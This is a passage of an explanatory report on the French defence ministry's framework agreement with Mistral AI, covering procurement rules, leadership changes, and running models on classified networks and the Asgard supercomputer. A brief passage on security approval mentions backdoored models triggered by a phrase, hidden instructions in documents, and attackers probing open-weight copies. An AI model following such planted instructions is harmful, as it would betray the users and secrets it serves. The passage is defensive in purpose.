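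AMIAD signed a similar document with Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Rafale fighter, at the Paris Air Show on 18 June 2025. According to Dassault Aviation (2025), the aim was to start research and development on several uses of AI in air combat. The French announcement, reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l'Agence ministérielle pour l'IA de défense (AMIAD)*, presents the arrangement as an example of *faire avec*, AMIAD's name for building things with a partner. AMIAD seems to use protocols to begin this kind of joint work, but it needed a contract to order licences or engineers' time from Mistral across the whole ministry.

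A protocol also does not exempt a public buyer from procurement rules. It can still help a company, because the company's staff learn what the buyer needs and get to know the people who will judge its offer.

### The nine months before the award

Just over nine months passed between the protocol and the notification of the framework agreement on 16 December 2025. Public sources do not show which products AMIAD and Mistral worked on in that time, whether the forces tested any of Mistral's models, or whether the ministry considered other suppliers. The clearest connection between the two documents comes from Reuters, where Marchandon wrote that the December deal "builds on" the March agreement.

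Asgard, the ministry's classified supercomputer, began operating in September, according to RSIS, so the ministry had a much better place to run and adapt large models by the time it signed the contract. Mistral was also gaining other government partners. It signed a strategic partnership with Luxembourg on 17 June, and Luxembourg's defence minister was among the country's representatives, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). That partnership was about innovation and the use of AI in general, and the defence minister's presence does not prove that it had a military part.

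Nobody outside the ministry knows when it began to prepare the purchase, so it is hard to say whether nine months is slow. The ministry was dissatisfied with how long it took to buy AI. In June 2026, Catherine Vautrin, by then the minister, declared defence AI an essential security interest and said that this would sometimes cut delays from months to weeks. According to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), ordinary procedures often fail to combine speed, the latest technology and trusted suppliers. The new status allows exceptional procedures under European law. It came six months after the award, so it cannot explain how Mistral won the contract. It covers AI built into systems that use or suppress force, which would leave out most office tools.

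### What the ministry needed by late 2025

The ministry's data problem was perhaps more pressing than its need for a better chat program. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that France's rules on defence secrets follow the old practice of locking paper documents in safes. Intelligence, tactical information about equipment, and logistics data sit in separate systems with different classifications, while AI is most useful when it can draw on all of them. He said his main challenge for 2025 was finding technical ways to bring such data together. A supplier's model that can run on the ministry's own machines makes this problem easier to work on, because the data can stay where it is, but does not solve it.

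The ministry planned to create 800 posts in 2026, including 240 for AI and digital work, 100 for intelligence and cyber defence, and 60 for speeding up weapons programmes, according to ANOCR's *Audition de la MINARM* (2025), a summary of the minister's budget hearing. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, reported that new spending commitments for defence research, foresight and innovation would rise by 27 per cent that year to €2.8 billion. The technologies to benefit included AI, quantum devices, hypersonic weapons, robotics and space. None of these figures is broken down to show any money for Mistral.

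### New leaders at the ministry and the DGA

Vautrin took over the ministry on 12 October 2025, after Lecornu had become prime minister. Four weeks later the government replaced Emmanuel Chiva, the head of the DGA, with Patrick Pailloux.

Chiva had run the procurement directorate (DGA) since July 2022. He holds a doctorate in biomathematics and AI, founded 13 companies in AI and military simulation, and led the Defence Innovation Agency before joining the DGA. Pailloux comes from information security. According to the ministry's notice, reproduced in AASSDN's *Patrick Pailloux nommé à la tête de la DGA* (2025), he became the first head of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, in 2009 and technical director of the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, in 2014. From July 2023 he ran the armed forces minister's private office.

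The government has not explained the change. The opposition deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked for the precise reasons in a written question, *Changement de direction à la DGA* (2025), and pointed out that Chiva's two predecessors had stayed for eight and five years. The ministry's answer of January 2026 confirmed the appointment and praised Chiva's work but gave no reason.

Journalists have suggested several reasons for Chiva's departure. Tran (2025), in *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate*, mentioned reports that Chiva had annoyed the big arms manufacturers by pressing them to produce faster, and his own staff by trying to shake up the organisation. One of Tran's sources thought industry had probably made clear that it wanted a change. A defence analyst told him that people had been talking about Chiva's departure since the start of the year. According to other reports, Pailloux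 had simply been looking for a new senior post. None of these reasons involves AI or Mistral.

An RSIS commentary associates Chiva with France's push for start-ups and rapid experiments, and interprets Pailloux's appointment as a sign that the ministry now wanted to secure its AI and make it permanent. This fits the two men's careers, and a framework agreement with one supplier fits the later aim fairly well. But the commentary interprets the appointment after the event, and it does not claim that the change at the DGA led to the award.

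Pailloux's later policy supports only part of this reading. In November 2026 La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reported that he had started a broad revision of the DGA's contract clauses to oblige manufacturers to supply open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. This makes AI a more regular part of procurement, as RSIS expected, but also leaves room for the small companies that Chiva had favoured.

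Pailloux, the new head of the DGA, is unlikely to have been behind the Mistral agreement in that role. He took up the post on 17 November, 29 days before the notification, which is very little time to prepare a three-year contract for most of the ministry. AMIAD also reports to the minister, not the DGA. If Pailloux influenced the agreement, he more probably did so in his previous job, running the minister's office. He held that job when Lecornu created AMIAD and when Rondepierre signed the protocol, and he stayed on under Vautrin until he moved to the DGA.

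## The agreement of December 2025: what it covers and what was not published

The ministry announced the framework agreement on 8 January 2026, 23 days after notifying Mistral of the award. Marchandon reported the award for Reuters the same day but did not give the notification date or the three-year term, which both come from Army Recognition.

"Notified" is more exact than "signed" because nobody has published a signature date. The supplier normally signs its offer first, and an official authorized to commit the state signs afterward, sometimes several weeks later. The contract takes effect only on notification.

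The ministry has not explained how the three-year term is structured. French public buyers often commit to a firm first year, after which the contract renews automatically each year unless the buyer objects. If this agreement works that way, its first renewal falls in mid-December 2026.

### How a framework agreement turns into orders

A framework agreement can take two forms, depending on how much it settles, according to GIP Maximilien's *Lexique* (2024), a glossary from a public procurement portal for the Paris region. French Business Law's *Article R2362-1 of the French Public procurement code* gives, in English, the rule for defence contracts. If the agreement fixes all the terms, the buyer issues purchase orders (*bons de commande*). If it leaves some terms open, the buyer and the supplier must sign a subsequent contract (*marché subséquent*) for each need.

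A purchase order is quick because the agreement already contains a price list and nothing is left to negotiate. The buyer states what it wants, in what quantity and by when. A subsequent contract takes longer, but it suits work that nobody could describe or price in advance. Such a contract can complete the agreement's original terms but cannot substantially change them.

One agreement can combine the two. In a notice on TED (2026), the European Union's online journal of public tenders, the DGA described a three-part defence agreement with a single supplier. A firm part pays for developing, installing and starting up a system. Purchase orders cover annual maintenance, fault diagnosis and training, and subsequent contracts cover any new functions the DGA may want. The Mistral agreement could sensibly have the same structure, with licences on a price list and adapted models under subsequent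 contracts, but the ministry has not said whether it does.

A minimum in a framework agreement commits the buyer to order that amount, and the supplier can claim compensation if the buyer orders less. Without a minimum, the buyer is free to order nothing. Once orders reach the maximum, nothing more can be ordered under the agreement, even if its term has not expired. France has required a maximum in ordinary framework agreements since 2022, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. DGA (2024) then revised its model clauses for defence contracts to take account of maximum amounts. The Mistral agreement therefore probably has a maximum, which may be far above what the ministry intends to spend.

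An ordinary framework agreement can normally last up to four years, and one for defence or security up to seven. This agreement's three-year term is within both limits, so it does not show which rules the ministry followed. Buyers must place their orders before the agreement expires, but the work can continue for a time afterwards.

### Defence contracts and the waiving of competition

French law treats defence and security contracts as a separate category of public contract, according to a note from the finance ministry's legal directorate (DAJ, 2019). The category includes military equipment, and supplies and services for security purposes that involve classified information. The current rules apply to purchases begun since 1 April 2019, according to *Nouveau Code de la Commande Publique*, a guide from the defence and aerospace industry's associations (CIDEF-GIFAS, 2019).

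Two parts of the procurement code matter here, Book III and Book V, and the DGA's lawyers wrote their model clauses for both (David and Beauchene 2023, *Recueil commenté de clauses contractuelles-types MDS*, title page). Book III sets the normal rules for defence contracts. The buyer generally has to publish a notice and let companies compete, though it can choose whom to invite and can require them to protect secrets. Book V covers contracts that the law exempts from those duties, for instance because following them would force the state to reveal information that must stay secret for its essential security.

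The defence rules in Book III are the most likely regime for the Mistral agreement, although the ministry has not confirmed this. Software meant for classified networks, supplied with engineers who will work on them, fits the definition much better than an office assistant, which is not obviously military equipment. A buyer with good reason to combine civil and military needs in one contract can apply the defence rules to all of it. AMIAD also routinely works under these rules. The Ministère des Armées' job notice *Acheteur marchés publics F/H*, for a buyer to join the agency in January 2027, includes Book III procedures in the work.

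Even under Book III, the buyer can sometimes award a contract directly to one company. The permitted grounds include urgency caused by a crisis, an earlier tender that brought no suitable offer, and certain research services. The most relevant ground for software is that only one company can do the job, for technical reasons or because it holds exclusive rights. The ministry's military aircraft maintenance service relied on that ground to buy helicopter parts, explaining in its notice on TED that Airbus Helicopters was the only supplier.

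The same argument would be weaker for Mistral. Only Mistral can license its closed models, so if the ministry defined its need as "Mistral's models", no one else could have supplied them. If it defined the need as language models that run on its own computers, several companies could have bid, including integrators working with open-weight models. A direct award on this ground would depend heavily on how the ministry defined its need, and that definition is not public.

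The EU treaty also lets a member state set aside the usual rules where its essential security interests require it. France could already invoke the treaty for an individual contract before the Ministère des Armées declared defence AI an essential security interest in June 2026. For later purchases, the ministry has put AMIAD in charge of applying the decision and devising faster ways to buy. The European rules may change as well, since the 2009 directive on defence procurement is due for reform. *Vers la réforme de la directive 2009/81/CE sur les marchés publics* (Santopinto, 2026), a note from the French think tank IRIS, discusses that reform.

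The ministry may instead have held a competition that Mistral won. The March 2025 protocol would not have ruled this out. The present code lets buyers consult companies before a purchase as long as this does not distort competition, as did the decree that previously governed defence purchases (Ministère des Armées, 2016). After working with one candidate for nine months, the ministry would have had to take some care to treat the others equally, for example by giving them the same technical information.

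### An illustrative order

The following example is an illustration. The workshop, the order and all the figures are invented.

Technicians at a Navy repair workshop search 50,000 pages of scanned manuals by hand. The head of the workshop wants a tool that answers questions from the manuals and shows the page each answer came from. AMIAD checks whether GenIAl can already do this and finds that it can't, because the manuals are on a separate network.

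A buyer then looks at the price list in the framework agreement. A one-year licence is €60,000 and an engineer's time is €1,200 a day. The workshop needs one licence and 20 days of work, so the purchase order comes to €84,000. If the agreement has a maximum of €30 million and other units have already ordered €5 million, €24.916 million remains for everyone else.

An official has to sign the order, and not every commander may do so. Each service in the ministry authorises signatories by name. A typical example is *Décision n° 2026_D_259/ARM/EMA/SCA/PFC PARIS* (2026), from Plate-forme commissariat Paris, the Paris office of the forces' administrative support service. It lists who may sign contracts, including subsequent contracts under a framework agreement, and who may sign the documents that carry out existing contracts.

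After Mistral receives the order, it supplies the software and sends engineers to help the network's operators install it. A security authority approves the system for the manuals' level of classification. The technicians then test it with questions whose answers they already know. If the results meet the standard in the order, the buyer accepts the delivery and the state pays, normally within 30 days. Otherwise, the buyer can ask for corrections, reduce the price or refuse the delivery.

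Suppose the workshop also wants something the price list does not include, such as a model fine-tuned on ten years of repair records. The buyer then needs a subsequent contract. It asks Mistral for an offer and negotiates the price, the tests and who may keep the resulting model. Mistral is the only supplier in the agreement, so no rival offer will hold the price down, and the buyer needs someone who can judge how much work the job takes.

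### Who may order

The armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated public bodies may use the agreement. Reuters named the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), ONERA and SHOM only as examples of such bodies. No public source says whether the Gendarmerie is included.

A complete list of the buyers covered by the agreement probably exists. In French Business Law's translation, *Article R2362-6* allows only buyers identified in the tender notice, the invitation or another consultation document to place orders under Book III defence contracts. If that rule applies, a public body not identified in one of those documents cannot simply join later.

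A regiment might also be able to use Mistral's models without being allowed to order them, since AMIAD, which steers the agreement, could buy licences centrally and distribute them. According to Defensemirror.com's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026), the entitled bodies also gain access to Mistral's teams of scientists and engineers. That access is harder to share than software, because the company has a limited number of specialists cleared to work on secret systems.

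No source documents a use of the agreement by the CEA, ONERA or SHOM. Army Recognition suggests some uses, but these appear to be its own ideas rather than part of the ministry's release. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) noted at the time that nobody had disclosed specific uses. By October 2026 Thierry had linked the partnership to drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and the Pendragon robots, but those are projects of the forces and the ministry's own agencies.

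ONERA studies aircraft, missiles, engines and spacecraft. It runs large wind tunnels and developed the radar France uses to track satellites passing overhead. Army Recognition expects ONERA to use Mistral's models for aeronautical and defence research. The models could plausibly help its engineers search decades of test reports or write code for simulations, although the simulations would still need specialised physics software.

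Besides its charts, SHOM publishes tide tables and sailing directions. It also gives the Navy information on the seabed and the water, which affect how far sonar can detect a submarine. Army Recognition proposes that SHOM use the models to process hydrographic and geospatial data. A language model would be more useful for text than for raw depth soundings. It could, for example, compare the many notices that warn sailors of a new wreck or a missing buoy.

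The CEA is by far the largest of the three and does the widest range of work. Besides nuclear research, its civil laboratories work on batteries, microchips, medicine and the climate. A separate military applications division handles its warhead work and is responsible for the reactors in the Navy's submarines. Since France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, the division has relied on supercomputer simulations and laboratory experiments with powerful lasers and X-rays.

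The CEA's access to the agreement therefore does not show that Mistral's models are used for nuclear weapons. Reuters named the organisation as a whole, not its military division, and no order from either is public. Even an order from the military division could be for translation, purchasing or ordinary programming. The president, not the CEA, decides on the use of nuclear weapons, and the armed forces operate the missiles, submarines and aircraft. Secrecy makes it impossible to rule out a connection with warhead research, but the CEA's place on the list is not enough evidence of one.

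### What the ministry did not publish

The most obvious omission is the agreement's value, for which neither the ministry nor Mistral has given a minimum, a maximum or an estimate. Some online accounts wrongly described a "$14B deal". Fourteen billion dollars was roughly Mistral's valuation after its September 2025 funding round, as TechRepublic correctly reported. Spread over three years, a contract of that size would have brought Mistral about $4.7 billion a year, more than ten times its annual revenue run rate in February 2026. It would also have cost around six times what the ministry plans to spend on all its AI and data work from 2024 to 2030.

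Army Recognition argues that the agreement's undisclosed value matters less than the institutional signal that France wants a domestic AI industry inside its defence planning. This is reasonable as a comment on policy, but it is hard to tell how strong the signal is without the figure. A ceiling of €5 million would suggest a series of trials, while one of €200 million would suggest that the ministry meant to build much of its software on Mistral's products.

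A military purpose does not by itself prevent the ministry from publishing an agreement's value. On 11 December 2025, five days before the notification, SatNews' *Airbus Defence and Space Awarded €50 Million Framework to Integrate Sovereign AI* (2025) reported a €50 million DGA agreement to put AI into weapons and military information systems, with AMIAD closely involved. The notice for the helicopter parts gave a maximum of €201.25 million. These figures are no guide to the value of the Mistral agreement, which covers quite different work.

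It is just as unclear how the ministry chose Mistral. The natural places to look are TED, which publishes notices for larger contracts across the EU, and BOAMP, the French state's bulletin of contract notices. The ministry uses both for agreements that serve many of its bodies. It put consulting work for itself and its public establishments out to open tender in the TED notice *La réalisation de prestations de conseil au profit des organismes et services*. On BOAMP, *Accord-cadre relatif aux audits internes de type ISO* (2026) advertised internal audits for the DGA and for the ministry's staffs, directorates and services.

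Web searches bring up no notice on either site naming Mistral AI as the ministry's supplier. This is fairly weak evidence, because search engines index only some of the notices. A call for competition would also not have named the winner, and its title could have been too general to recognise.

An award notice would be more informative. Under the EU's defence directive, a buyer normally has to send one within 48 days of concluding a framework agreement, here by about 2 February 2026. The notice may omit details that would harm defence interests or the supplier's legitimate commercial interests. A contract under Book V may need no notice at all, so if there is none, an exemption is the most likely explanation. Only a full search of the portals or a statement from the ministry could establish that.

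No order under the agreement is public either, which is less surprising because the directive does not require a separate notice for each order placed under a framework agreement. The ministry could therefore have bought a great deal or very little without publishing a notice on TED. Mistral AI's April 2026 page on the collaboration does not mention the framework agreement.

It is also unclear whether Mistral has any exclusive rights. Under French practice, a buyer with a purchase-order agreement generally has to order what it covers from the company that holds it, unless the terms say otherwise. How much this restricts the ministry depends on how it described its needs. An agreement to supply Mistral's own products would leave the ministry free to use other companies' models, whereas one to supply language models in general might not. The Airbus agreement shows that Mistral did not become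 the ministry's only AI supplier.

The ministry has published no performance requirements. A software contract would usually set response times, hours of support and deadlines for fixing security flaws. For language models, it could also set a minimum score on the ministry's own test questions or require Mistral to supply new versions as it releases them. Such updates would matter a lot over three years, because a model delivered in early 2026 will be badly out of date by 2028. The ministry has not published any restrictions on military use either, so the public information about the agreement does not show whether Mistral has excluded any purpose.

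The exit terms may matter most in the long run. If the ministry has installed open-weight models, the published licences should let it keep running them after December 2028. It can keep running closed models, and models that Mistral has fine-tuned for the forces, only if it bought a permanent licence rather than one that ends with the agreement. Using the fine-tuned models may also require the consent of both sides.

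Whatever the contract says, French law lets a public buyer end it for a reason of general interest, provided the buyer compensates the supplier. The ministry could therefore leave if, for example, a foreign company bought Mistral, but it would need a clause in the agreement to keep using a closed model after that. Neither side has said whether the agreement contains one.

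## Running Mistral's models on French military computers

When the ministry announced the agreement, Mistral promised on LinkedIn to deploy its products "on France's own infrastructure". That could mean either the ministry's own machines in a ministry building or a private cloud, where a company reserves part of its data centre for one customer. Army Recognition lists both among the options Mistral offers. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has published which networks get which kind of installation. The ministry has little choice for secret data, because such data has to stay on networks with no connection to the internet.

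### Getting a model onto a closed network

The ministry has not described how it installs Mistral's models. For a closed network, staff usually download the weights outside the network, or receive them from the developer, and compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes completely if a single digit of the file changes. If the code matches the developer's, nobody has altered the file on the way. Staff then carry the files inside on an encrypted drive, or send them through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only. Mistral Large 4, at about 1.06 terabytes, is small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive and would pass through a diode in under two and a half hours at one gigabit a second.

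Scanners check the incoming files for malware. Some older formats for model weights can carry executable code, so careful operators accept only formats that store just numbers. Scanners cannot detect whether someone has trained a model to misbehave when given a certain phrase, so staff also have to test the model's behaviour.

The system then needs security approval (*homologation*) before anyone uses it on real data. Language models pose some unusual security risks. A captured or forwarded document may contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the user had typed them. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can also download an identical copy and look for wording that tricks it, without access to the ministry's network.

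Running a model requires a serving program to load its weights onto the graphics processors, queue users' requests and return the answers. One widely used program is vLLM, which is free and open-source. According to vLLM (2026), its community develops it with Nvidia, the American software company Red Hat and a firm called Inferact, and produces a new build every day for Nvidia's newest machines. On an ordinary network, an operator can use one command to fetch such a build and the drivers and many smaller programs it needs, but on a closed network, staff have to check each of those files and keep copies on an internal server. The ministry's choice of serving software is not public, and Mistral may well supply its own.

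To read a classified document, a person needs both clearance at its level and a reason to know its contents. A tool that searches an archive therefore has to check the user's rights to each document before it passes any of the text to the model. The surrounding software must make this check, because the model may reveal any text it is given.

Logs record who asked what and when, so that security officers can spot someone collecting documents without good reason. Because the logs contain the questions, they are as sensitive as the data. Mistral cannot see them from outside, so its engineers cannot notice faults as quickly as they would if the model ran on the company's own servers. On a closed network, a cleared engineer has to visit, or work from a description of the fault with the secrets removed.

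Updates are slow because they follow the same route as the first installation. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview of 6 October 2026 and the release of the weights at the end of the month. In that time, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. An organisation that takes six months to approve a new version may miss several such gains. Skipping the tests to save time would be risky, because a new version may respond differently to instructions that worked well with the old one.

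### Classification levels and the need for a secret machine

France has had two levels of classified information since July 2021. *Secret* covers information whose disclosure could harm national defence and security, and *Très Secret* covers information whose disclosure would do exceptionally serious harm. They replaced a three-level system whose middle level was called *secret défense*. Lecornu still used the old name in a March 2024 speech, when he promised AMIAD's engineers a "secret défense" supercomputer (Ministère des Armées, 2024). *Diffusion Restreinte*, or restricted distribution, sits below both levels and is a protective marking rather than a classification. GenIAl runs on Intradef, a network limited to information marked *Diffusion Restreinte* or lower.

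A computer has to meet the rules for the most sensitive data it handles. Staff can therefore copy a public model onto a machine cleared for secret data, but they cannot process secret documents on Intradef's processors. Many of the files that interest AMIAD, such as sonar recordings or intelligence reports, are secret. In his interview with the Ministère des Armées, Rondepierre said that the ministry worked every day with a mass of often highly sensitive data but had no powerful machine to process it. He said the new supercomputer would provide "a fairly massive 'secret' level capacity". He did not mention *Très Secret* data, which may need separate equipment.

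### Asgard

That machine, Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien, an old fort in Suresnes, just outside Paris. Its name stands for *Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*, as the chairman of the defence committee explained at Rondepierre's hearing in the Assemblée nationale.

On 24 October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it had awarded the contract to a consortium of the American server and supercomputer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French telecoms company Orange. The ministry expected delivery in autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year. The machine seems to have arrived on time or slightly early, since the OECD's entry for its launch, *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), is dated 4 September 2025.

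According to RSIS, HPE designed Asgard, Nvidia supplied the graphics processors and Orange manages the software. RSIS describes the operation as fully under French control. When it placed the contract, the ministry required that Asgard have no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance maintain it. Both the armed forces and defence companies can use it, so a manufacturer can test its software on secret recordings without taking them away.

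The ministry calls Asgard the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe, but its October 2024 announcement doesn't give the computer's speed or number of processors. The ranking is hard to check because governments seldom publish the size of their classified computers. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes a dense cluster with fast internal links, separate compartments for different work, and storage for radar signals, video and underwater sound. It also gives no figures, and much of the description would fit any large, secure AI computer.

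The same article contrasts Asgard with American practice. The US Department of Defense spreads its computing over many centres and classified commercial clouds, which lets it add capacity on demand and make suppliers compete. France has put a large part of its secret AI capacity at a single site, Mont-Valérien. This makes access easier to control, but the teams have to share the machine, and a fire or long power failure there would affect them all.

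No public source shows a Mistral model running on Asgard. The clearest official account of the machine's use is in a programme for journalists. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026) states that by June 2026 Asgard was training AI models on the ministry's classified data, but does not identify the models. The Army Recognition article on the Mistral agreement includes a photograph of Asgard and presents the agreement and the computer as parts of one sovereign system. That is a reasonable reading of French policy, but not evidence that a Mistral model is installed on Asgard. Still, AMIAD has quite likely at least tried one there, since several are free to download, the agency already works with Mistral, and the ministry bought Asgard partly to specialise existing models.

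Everyday use probably happens on machines other than Asgard, since a large training machine is poorly suited to answering thousands of small requests and most of the ministry's staff work on Intradef. Field headquarters need their own computers, as does the planned command system Arcadia. Mistral's models could therefore run on several kinds of machine, some much smaller than Asgard.

### How much memory Mistral Large 4 needs

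Mistral gives Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. The main release stores each parameter in one byte, so the calculation is short:

1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes

The published files are slightly larger, at 1.06 terabytes, according to *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), the technology blog Digital Matters' compilation of figures from Mistral, chip makers and serving guides. The graphics processors' memory has to hold all of this, and the largest models no longer fit on one desk-side machine, according to NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026).

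An Nvidia H200, a previous-generation data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model's 1,060 gigabytes takes at least eight of them. That leaves only 68 gigabytes free, which is too little. The machine also has to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress, and Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens at once. The guide for vLLM therefore spreads the model over 16 H200s in two servers.

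| Server with eight processors | Total memory | Left after loading the 1,060 GB model | Set-up in the serving guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | Full model on two servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | Compressed model on one server |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,040 GB | Full model on one server |
| AMD MI350X | about 2,300 GB | about 1,240 GB | Full model on one server |

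The compressed model in the table, also Mistral's, stores most of its parameters in about half a byte each, which reduces the files to 610 gigabytes. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. Outside developers have shrunk the model to 233 gigabytes, though rounding parameters that heavily usually makes a model noticeably worse.

When the ministry awarded the agreement, Mistral's largest open-weight model was Large 3. It has 675 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*, so it needs about 675 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Eight H200s can hold it with about 450 gigabytes to spare. A buyer who chose servers for Large 3 in December 2025 would have needed twice as many to run the full version of its successor less than a year later, or would have had to use the compressed version.

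These requirements are for one copy of the model. Thousands of simultaneous users might need several copies, and the number depends on how long their documents are. A few dozen processors are a small share of a supercomputer, but even eight are a lot of equipment to power and cool on a warship or in a brigade headquarters, where a smaller model makes more sense.

Running one's own copy is also expensive. Mistral charges about $2.10 per million tokens that Large 4 generates on the company's servers. Digital Matters calculates that a rented server with eight processors would have to generate about 17,000 tokens a second continuously to match that price. Few organisations have that much work for a model, and the operator of a closed network cannot sell idle hours to anyone else. The blog recommends self-hosting only when data cannot leave the owner's systems, as is the case with the ministry's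 secret files.

### Who could withdraw each layer

"France's own infrastructure" consists of several layers, controlled by different people. The weights are the most secure layer, because once a copy is on a ministry machine, Mistral cannot recall it or change it remotely. If Mistral, or a foreign buyer of the company, refused to supply later versions, the existing model would keep working, though its knowledge and abilities would slowly become outdated.

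The licence can still restrict how the ministry and its contractors use a model. Large 3 has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Large 4 has a more restrictive one. *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a newsletter article (Maier, 2026), explains that anyone may run, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. The ministry's own use appears to be permitted. A contractor that ran Large 4 for defence companies might need Mistral's permission, unless the framework agreement already grants it. The use of closed models depends entirely on terms that are not public.

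The serving software would also keep working after a break with its suppliers, at least for a while. Nobody can revoke an installed copy of vLLM, and AMIAD's engineers could fix its code themselves. Nvidia's drivers are harder to replace, because much of their code is closed. If Nvidia stopped updates, the installed version would still run the installed models, but new security flaws would go unpatched and a future model might need functions the old drivers lacked.

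The ministry could lose the people who maintain Asgard more easily than it could lose the files. Orange could leave at the end of its contract, and Mistral could recall its engineers. In either case Asgard would not stop immediately, but faults would take longer to repair. Because the maintenance staff must be cleared French citizens, a foreign government cannot simply order them home, and another French contractor could hire some of them. AMIAD's own experts reduce the risk further. At his hearing, Rondepierre named AI for nuclear deterrence as a field where the ministry needs in-house capacity.

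HPE could stop delivering spare parts for Asgard or expanding it. The computer would keep working, but its capacity would shrink as components failed. The ministry could buy a successor from Bull, a French supercomputer maker that the state has taken back into public ownership. On 2 October 2026, Bull opened a new €80 million production building in Angers that doubles the site's capacity, according to *"On ne pouvait pas décaler", comment Bull a reconstruit son usine* (Boero, 2026), which describes the plant as the only supercomputer factory in Europe. A month earlier, Bull had won a €387 million contract for Lumi-AI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, according to *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026).

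The Ministère des Armées had already announced an industrial plan for defence supercomputers on the day it ordered Asgard. The DGA was in charge, and the CEA's military division, the foreign intelligence service, AMIAD and the DIRISI took part. The plan could include research on new machine designs, a joint research chair or support for innovation.

But a French supercomputer still needs processors, and this is where France depends most on the United States. Lumi-AI will use accelerators from AMD, another American company, according to Rahmoune (2026) in *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros*. The US government therefore still controls exports after a move from Nvidia to AMD. Mistral also depends on American processors. It trained Large 4 on Nvidia processors in its own European data centres over roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026)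 in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

American export rules cover advanced AI processors, and the US government can tighten them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most of the world but exempted France and 17 other partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. A ban on sales to France would do its damage slowly and mostly to future models, because it would not switch off the chips already in Suresnes. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its processors contain no kill switches, and a remote command would have trouble reaching a computer with no internet connection. The ministry could keep using its chips for perhaps five years but could not add more. If Mistral lost access to new chips too, it would have great difficulty training a competitive successor to Large 4.

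According to RSIS, the ministry acknowledges this dependence. For now, it wants strict data security when it deals with foreign companies, and in the long run it wants advanced hardware to be produced in Europe. RSIS calls the result "operational autonomy" and considers full technological independence unlikely. That is a fair description of Asgard, but it is less ambitious than the ministry's own language in June 2026. In a text reposted by AASSDN, the ministry called for complete control of defence AI over its whole life cycle, from design to deployment.

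The last layer is the applicable law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to comply with valid warrants and court orders for data they possess or control, even if they store it abroad. A company can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order, but only on limited grounds. If the ministry ran a Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud, even in a data centre in France, an American court could order Microsoft to produce the ministry's data.

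The Act applies to very little at Mont-Valérien. HPE and Nvidia made the equipment, but an order can only compel them to produce data they hold or control, and they should have none from a disconnected machine that French staff maintain. Failed drives could be an exception if they are returned to the manufacturer with data on them, but secure sites normally destroy them to prevent this. An American court might also claim authority over Mistral because it does business in the United States. That would matter only for material Mistral had kept on its own systems, such as cloud service logs or copies of a customer's documents.

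Army Recognition warns that foreign models subject to American cloud and data laws pose a strategic risk. This warning applies when an American company runs the model for a customer. If the ministry copies an American open-weight model onto its own computers, the CLOUD Act has no effect because no American company holds the data. Secrecy therefore depends more on where the model runs and who operates it than on the developer's nationality.

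### What independence costs in capability

A ministry that accepts only models whose weights it can hold gives up the best ones, because the leading American laboratories do not release the weights of their strongest models. Mistral's best model, Large 4, is some way behind those. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gives it a score of 26 on its general Intelligence Index, which puts it tenth of 23 models in the comparison that Maier reports. Large 4 is the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but Mistral ranks it behind the leading Chinese ones in its own documentation. In its launch announcement, Mistral stressed a large lead over open-weight models "developed in the US or Europe", which excludes the stronger Chinese models.

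Large 4 does better in programming. Mistral reports that it scored 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, just ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3 per cent. It also ties with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents while using 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. On a closed network, using fewer tokens matters more than a point or two of accuracy, because the number of processors is fixed and shorter answers leave more of them free for other users.

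The gap with American models is much wider. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64 per cent of cases, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, to Large 4 in 78 per cent. Mistral published these results, so they are unlikely to make Large 4 look worse than it is.

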